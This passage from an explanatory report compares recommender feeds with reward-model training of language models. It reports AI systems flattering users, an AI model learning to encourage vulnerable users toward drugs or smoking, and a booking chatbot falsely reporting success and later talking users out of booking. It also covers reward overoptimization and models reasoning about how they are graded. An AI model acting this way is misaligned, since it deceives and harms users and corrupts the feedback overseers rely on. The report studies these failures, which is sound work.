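The evidence that cross-party approval indicates quality is fairly good. In a 2020 Facebook study, comments that drew engagement from politically diverse people tended to be more respectful and helpful than comments that appealed to one side. Twitter's researchers found in 2022 that the notes Birdwatch favoured were rated more helpful and did better at correcting false beliefs. Facebook also used disapproval from diverse people to identify accounts that post low-quality content, which improved answers to "is this high quality" by more than 2%.

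The evidence that ranking by approval from both parties improves a whole feed is weaker. *Diverse Approval* was the closest test of this in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, and it had no significant effect on polarization. It was also the only one of the five algorithms that reduced time on X, possibly because posts acceptable to everyone are somewhat dull. However, the test used a language model to predict what each party would like, and ranking by real approval from both sides might have selected different posts.

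### Feeds that follow written instructions

Surveys and classifiers apply the same questions to everyone, but language models let users describe the feed they want. This description comes from the deliberate self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, because the user writes it before the tempting posts appear.

Early research has mostly studied how to design these tools. *Bonsai* (2025) asked people to think aloud while they created a feed by describing it in ordinary language. *PILOT* (2025) compared three sets of controls, two of which accept written requests. Its language model helps turn a request into filters and weights but never ranks the posts, so users can see what an instruction did and undo it.

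People aren't very good at describing what they want on the first try. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) used an interactive interview to ask users about gaps and unusual cases in their descriptions. Participants significantly preferred the resulting Bluesky feeds to ones based on their unaided descriptions. The study compared two kinds of custom feed, so it provides little evidence about whether people would choose either kind over an engagement-ranked feed, or would keep using it.

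*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (October 2026) proposes keeping a log of a user's instructions, with buttons to strengthen or weaken each one. But people who rarely press a "see less" button may not write instructions either. Instructions could also harm society. When Milli and colleagues simulated a timeline from users' stated preferences, much of the hostility disappeared because the timeline showed fewer posts from users' political opponents.

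### Whether the new signals can be gamed

People can game any of these signals once it affects ranking. Stray and colleagues had meant to promote comments that showed nuance, but dropped that classifier because it mostly responded to length. If a platform had used it for everyone, people could have gained visibility by padding their comments. Platforms can also misuse their own surveys. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can try different wordings until the answers to an innocuous question justify a demotion it already wanted to make.

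The experiments can't show how serious this problem would be in practice, because each changed the feeds of only a limited group, which gave creators little reason to adapt. Creators on Reels now have more reason, since Meta uses predicted interest in ranking for everyone. They can't see the survey answers, but they can see which videos gain views, and may learn to make videos that the model rates as satisfying.

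Experiments lasting weeks to months provide moderate support for the claim that correcting the objective improves outcomes. Adding a better signal usually improves closely related measures by a few percent, while engagement changes little or rises. Effects on broader outcomes are much smaller, and the one large test that measured well-being found no effect. A platform could check whether the gains last by keeping one survey question out of both training and launch decisions, then asking it again a year later, once creators have had time to adapt.

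## Reward models and user feedback in language models

Broadly, companies train language models such as ChatGPT first to predict text and then to write answers that people prefer. Nobody can write down a formula for what people prefer, so companies train a reward model to estimate it from people's choices. The reward model is a proxy, like a feed's value model, but it is much easier to experiment on. A researcher can copy a language model and optimize the same proxy weakly or strongly, which outsiders can't do with Facebook's ranking.

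### From pairwise choices to a penalty for drifting

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the standard method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A reward model, usually a language model adapted to output a single number, learns to give the chosen answers higher scores. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is

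P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If two responses have equal scores, each has an even chance of being chosen. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

The company then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. Because the reward model has seen only certain kinds of answers, its scores become less reliable as the new answers get stranger. Companies therefore usually subtract a penalty:

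objective = average score − λ × divergence from the starting model

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if the model hasn't changed, and grows as the model gives more probability to answers that the original would rarely write. The best solution to this problem multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(score/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the original model gives a plain answer 90% of the time and a flattering one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the flattering one 1 point higher. With a penalty weight of λ = 1, the flattering answer's share rises to 23%. With λ = 0.25 it rises to 86%, and without a penalty it rises to 100%. The penalty limits the change but doesn't distinguish between good and bad changes, so a factual correction with the same starting share and 1-point advantage would increase its share by the same amount.

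### The overoptimization curves

The best-known attempt to measure how far a company should optimize a language model against a reward model is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which Leo Gao and two colleagues at OpenAI released in 2022 and published in 2023. Measuring real preferences at every step would have required a huge number of human judgements, so they used a large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized language models against the smaller models and checked how the gold score changed.

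They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. With d as the square root of the divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

α determines how quickly the true score rises at first, and β determines how quickly the gains shrink. Both depend on the reward model. The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the first curve is easy to calculate. The table uses invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, with the true score in standard deviations.

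| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

More than half of the possible gain in the true score comes from choosing among four answers. The true score peaks at d = α/2β, or about 1,400 answers. Choosing among 43 times as many lowers it by 0.09 from the peak, and the gain would return to zero only with roughly 200 billion answers. The reversal claim therefore holds in this example, but nobody using best-of-n sampling would end up below the starting point. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this practical limit. Each step starts from the model that the previous step produced, so ordinary training can move much further from the original model.

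Gao's team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The falling curve suggests that the error is not simply independent and normally distributed, since such error would reduce the gains without reversing them. The paper attributes most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization produces answers unlike any that the reward model was trained on.

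The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, with or without a penalty for drifting, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. Gao's team warned that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Larger reward models and more comparisons helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance.

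Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the safe distance depends on the amount of data. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger gold model. The highest true score they could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, a hundred times as much data, from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000, would increase the gain by only about 25%. The pattern held even when they made a third of the labels wrong. In their theory, the divergence a company allows should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a smaller allowance wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization.

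Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preference comparisons, and found that the curve used to describe overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fitted the results of these methods well. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

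Optimizing a proxy can also fail when the model being trained is a judge. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for writing critiques that resembled human ones. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques, which raised its reward for resemblance while its reward for reaching the right verdict declined.

These curves measure only the loss caused by the small reward model's errors in learning the gold model's scores, which are defined as the truth. On Facebook, the main worry was that comments, even if predicted perfectly, were a poor measure of what users wanted. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* acknowledges that it leaves out the equivalent mismatch between what labellers choose and what people intend. More data would help with the reward model's errors, but not with this mismatch.

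### Hearts as a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Meta that is much closer to a recommender. It used the "Love" reaction, a heart that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to an answer. About 0.1% of answers receive one. Meta chose this signal partly because new users who gave hearts more often were more likely to still be active in their second week.

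The team trained a reward model on a million answers to predict whether an answer would receive a heart, and added it to existing reward models for helpfulness and safety. They trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
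|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, which explains the "bye" column. Answers that contained a goodbye were twice as likely as average to get a heart. Training picked up this correlation, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had typed something unclear. This is a clear case of causal Goodhart, since saying goodbye doesn't make a conversation good. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

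No recommender platform has published a test like this, in which the weight on engagement rises in steps and everything else stays the same. When the weight tripled, the gain in hearts slightly less than tripled but the loss in helpfulness quadrupled, so helpfulness fell more for each heart gained. It is less clear whether this is a reversal, because the helpfulness score comes from another reward model and fell from the first step instead of rising and then falling. Han and colleagues also attribute part of the loss to competition, because training devoted to winning hearts is not available for improving helpfulness. They don't report whether users of the three versions came back at different rates, which a recommender team would most want to know.

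### GPT-4o in April 2025

The most famous case of user feedback going wrong in a chatbot is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

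OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

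The update did well in standard evaluations before launch, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. It launched the update based on the positive results, and later said this was "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

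Someone who had worked on a news feed would have recognized most of this:

| Step | A typical feed change | The GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Weighted sum of predicted reactions and quality scores | Weighted combination of reward signals |
| Change | New weight or prediction | Thumbs signal added, along with other changes |
| Live test | One to two weeks on a random group | Small A/B test |
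| Measures | Clicks, views, quality scores | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences, usage |
| Warning signs | Staff memos, user surveys | Unease among expert testers |
| Decision | Launch if the numbers are good | Launched because the numbers were good |
| Correction | Three years for Facebook's angry reaction | Four to five days |

In both settings, the company judged the change partly by the kind of signal it had optimized. If a model is trained to give answers that get a thumbs-up, a test that counts thumbs-up ratings is unlikely to reveal what is wrong with those answers.

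OpenAI's account is good evidence that approval metrics failed to detect the problem, but weaker evidence that the thumbs signal caused it. OpenAI calls its causal explanation an "early assessment", and it published neither the weight on the new signal nor a comparison with a version trained without it. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

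The episode is a clearer example of misspecification than most of the Facebook cases. Zuckerberg was unwilling to give up much MSI to reduce misinformation, whereas OpenAI withdrew a version that users had rated well, because it conflicted with the company's written rules for model behaviour. OpenAI also said it would start testing for sycophancy before launches and would block a launch over behaviour even when the A/B results looked good.

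Sycophancy apparently fell afterwards. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, an entry on a site that collects benchmark results, reports that sycophancy in the main GPT-5 model fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users, though these figures are preliminary. The entry doesn't give the underlying rates or the measurement method, so it is better evidence that sycophancy fell than of how much it fell.

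### Learning which users to flatter

A system can perform well on average while treating a small group of users very badly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on feedback could produce this result. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model.

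In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence. A minority were "gameable", meaning they gave good ratings to answers that encouraged them to give in. The other users gave good ratings to sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to identify them from clues in the conversation and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate answers.

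A launch test would probably have counted this as a success. If 2% of users are gameable and harmful encouragement raises their thumbs-up rate from 20% to 80%, the overall rate rises by 1.2 percentage points. Published benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem either, since the model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same on them as it had before training.

In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The false reports stopped, but the chatbot began talking users out of booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. Adding ordinary safety data, up to three quarters of the training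 data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved the model's benchmark scores.

In a third setting, which is close to Russell's claim about recommenders, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Training led the model to give advice that left out the risks and made users more likely to try it. As with the simulated recommenders, the only incentive available to the model was one the researchers had built in, and they call the setup unrealistic.

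The obvious objection to the study is that its users were simulated. The researchers reply that the results would hold even if only a few people gave feedback of this kind, which seems hard to deny. But simulations can't show whether real conversations contain clear enough clues for a model to learn to identify those people among millions of others. Paid labellers are at least a somewhat safer source of feedback, because the model usually knows nothing about who will judge its answer and can't tailor it to that person's weaknesses.

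### Whether people want flattery, and what it does to them

The evidence on whether users reliably prefer flattery is more mixed than the GPT-4o case suggests. If they did, any system trained on their approval would drift towards flattery.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. In a live experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. Yet they were more willing to use it again, and they rated its answers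 about 9% higher in quality, according to the 2025 preprint.

The best counterevidence comes from economics. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make choices in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, talking to it brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, apparently because it also told them things they hadn't considered. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite.

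These two results are compatible because they have different baselines. Cheng's team compared a flattering adviser with a franker one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering adviser with no adviser. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot even more sycophantic, the benefit shrank. A flattering chatbot can therefore be better than no adviser and still worse than it should be, and misspecification usually means this kind of loss.

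Users also seem to like flattery only up to a point. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned about 400 people to use one of four versions of a chatbot to discuss policy or improve an email. Participants found the version instructed to put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they rated the two deliberately sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one. The quality of their final emails didn't differ significantly.

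Participants in that study either discussed questions that have no correct answer, such as a four-day working week, or got feedback on an email. Their ratings may reflect how the chatbot delivered criticism more than how accurate it was, so they don't show that users dislike accuracy. The accuracy-first version did much better on a separate test of whether a model sticks to true answers under pressure, but participants never saw that test.

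Personal advice may be different. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Most of the reasons they gave were about feeling understood, not the quality of the advice. In the paper's three-week experiment with 1,364 people, those who discussed personal matters with a sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who used a neutral one, by 0.20 standard deviations. They didn't spend less time with other people.

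Researchers can also look for the cause of sycophancy in the data that reward models learn from. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta did this in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They graded how far answers agreed with the user in three public datasets of human choices between pairs of answers. The share of pairs in which the chosen answer agreed more than the rejected one exceeded the share in which it agreed less by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The agreement was often deserved because the user was right.

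How much people preferred agreeable answers depended heavily on who was choosing. When users made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, voters on Chatbot Arena, an open website for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. In a dataset designed to capture diverse values across five countries, people slightly favoured the less agreeable one. This suggests that a company can reduce the bias towards agreeable answers by changing whom it asks for feedback and how it asks.

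The largest effect Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured came from personalization. Placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. This required no further training, so a company with excellent preference data could still add sycophancy through a memory feature.

### Weaker and stronger optimizers on the same proxy

Live experiments on recommenders provide almost no evidence about the capability claim, that a stronger optimizer increases the loss from a given proxy. Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one tests an optimizer against no optimizer, rather than against a weaker one. The closest evidence is Carroll and colleagues' simulation, in which reinforcement learning raised engagement more than myopic training did but served users' original preferences worse. Language models provide several direct comparisons,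 but the results depend on what "stronger" means.

| What became stronger | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization (more answers to choose from, or longer training) | Reward model | True score rose, then fell |
| Weight on predicted hearts, 0.1 to 0.3 | Heart model and other weights | Helpfulness loss grew from 4% to 16% |
| Language model, 1.2 to 6 billion parameters | Reward model | Almost no change in overoptimization |
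| Language model, trained directly on comparisons | Method of training | Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length |
| Language model, Gemma-2 up to 27 billion parameters | Simulated users | Harmful behaviour emerged in every size tested |

Good evidence shows that, past some point, optimizing a fixed proxy harder increases the loss. This is consistent with the earlier calculation for larger pools of candidates.

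Much less evidence supports the idea that a more capable model does more damage under the same optimization pressure. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the larger language model started out better than the smaller one and gained less from training. But the two models' true scores peaked at nearly the same distance from their starting points, and the gap between proxy and true scores was almost identical. The results on length point the other way, since the weaker models relied more on a crude shortcut.

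The best reason for caution about these comparisons is that they used small models by today's standards. Gao's team expected no adversarial Goodhart, in which a model deliberately manipulates the reward model, because their models weren't powerful enough. They warned that the curves might break down once models were. That possibility is no longer remote. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. Such a model might find weaknesses in a reward model that a 6-billion-parameter model would never have found.

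However, when Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, they found no clear upward trend in sycophancy over time, even as products became more capable. This doesn't test the capability claim, because the companies were also changing their objectives. It does suggest that repairs have roughly kept pace with capability so far, at least for sycophancy.

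### Which recommender findings carry over

The two settings are similar enough for the comparison to be useful, but they differ in ways that affect almost every finding.

| Condition | Feeds | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Who produces the content | People and publishers, who adapt over months | The model itself, which changes during training |
| Strength of the optimizer | Chooses among existing posts | Can shift towards any answer the model is able to write |
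| Time horizon | Mostly immediate reactions | Mostly one answer or one conversation |
| Feedback | Plentiful clicks and likes, often automatic | Considered comparisons by labellers; rare thumbs and hearts from users |
| Can anyone check the result? | Rarely | Often in mathematics and code, rarely in personal advice |
| Long holdouts | Months or years at several platforms | Three weeks in the longest randomized study described here |

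Live tests can also favour the wrong version of a language model, as happened with GPT-4o. Waiting may not reveal the mistake, as it could with clickbait on Facebook and YouTube, where people eventually tired of it and left. People might not tire of flattery in the same way. In the three-week experiment, participants felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot, so a company that waited for retention figures might become more confident in the wrong version. The best counterargument is that Conlon and Schwardmann's participants liked the extra-sycophantic chatbot less within a single experiment. If that reaction is typical, a year-long holdout should detect it easily, but Naveed and Fain's participants showed no such dislike.

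Producer response works differently in chatbots than in feeds. A chatbot writes its own answers, and the effects of training on them appear only in the group that receives the new version. An A/B test of a chatbot can therefore measure an effect that a test of a feed can't, if the company measures the right thing. Training also adapts to a reward far faster than publishers do. The goodbyes in Meta's experiment appeared after a day or two of computing, whereas Facebook's data scientists were still arguing about publishers more than a year after MSI began.

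The null results on political attitudes offer little reassurance about chatbots. The Meta election experiments changed feeds that were mostly not about politics, whereas a chatbot discusses the user's own question directly. In the live experiment on personal conflicts, one conversation moved people's sense of being in the right by about a point on a seven-point scale, far more than three months of a different feed changed any attitude. However, the researchers measured this immediately after the conversation, and the effect may not last. The emotional effects of hostile posts on X had vanished within days of that experiment ending.

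Long-term evidence on chatbots is scarce and much weaker than evidence from a platform holdout. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, for about a year. It links sustained companionship to lower well-being through less contact with other people. But only 439 of the 1,182 participants returned for the second survey, and the study did not assign anyone to use the service, so people may have turned to it because they were becoming lonelier.

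Evidence from recommender systems on how to fix a misspecified objective applies best to language models when answers are hard to check. In mathematics or programming, a company can reward correct results instead of user approval, which feeds have never been able to do. For advice about a marriage or a job, where it can't check the answer, it is in much the same position as Facebook. It can ask a more representative group of people better questions and give quick reactions less weight. Experiments on feeds suggest that these changes bring modest gains on closely related measures. The booking chatbot is a reason to expect less from filters that only remove bad examples, since the model may learn a less obvious way to earn the same reward.
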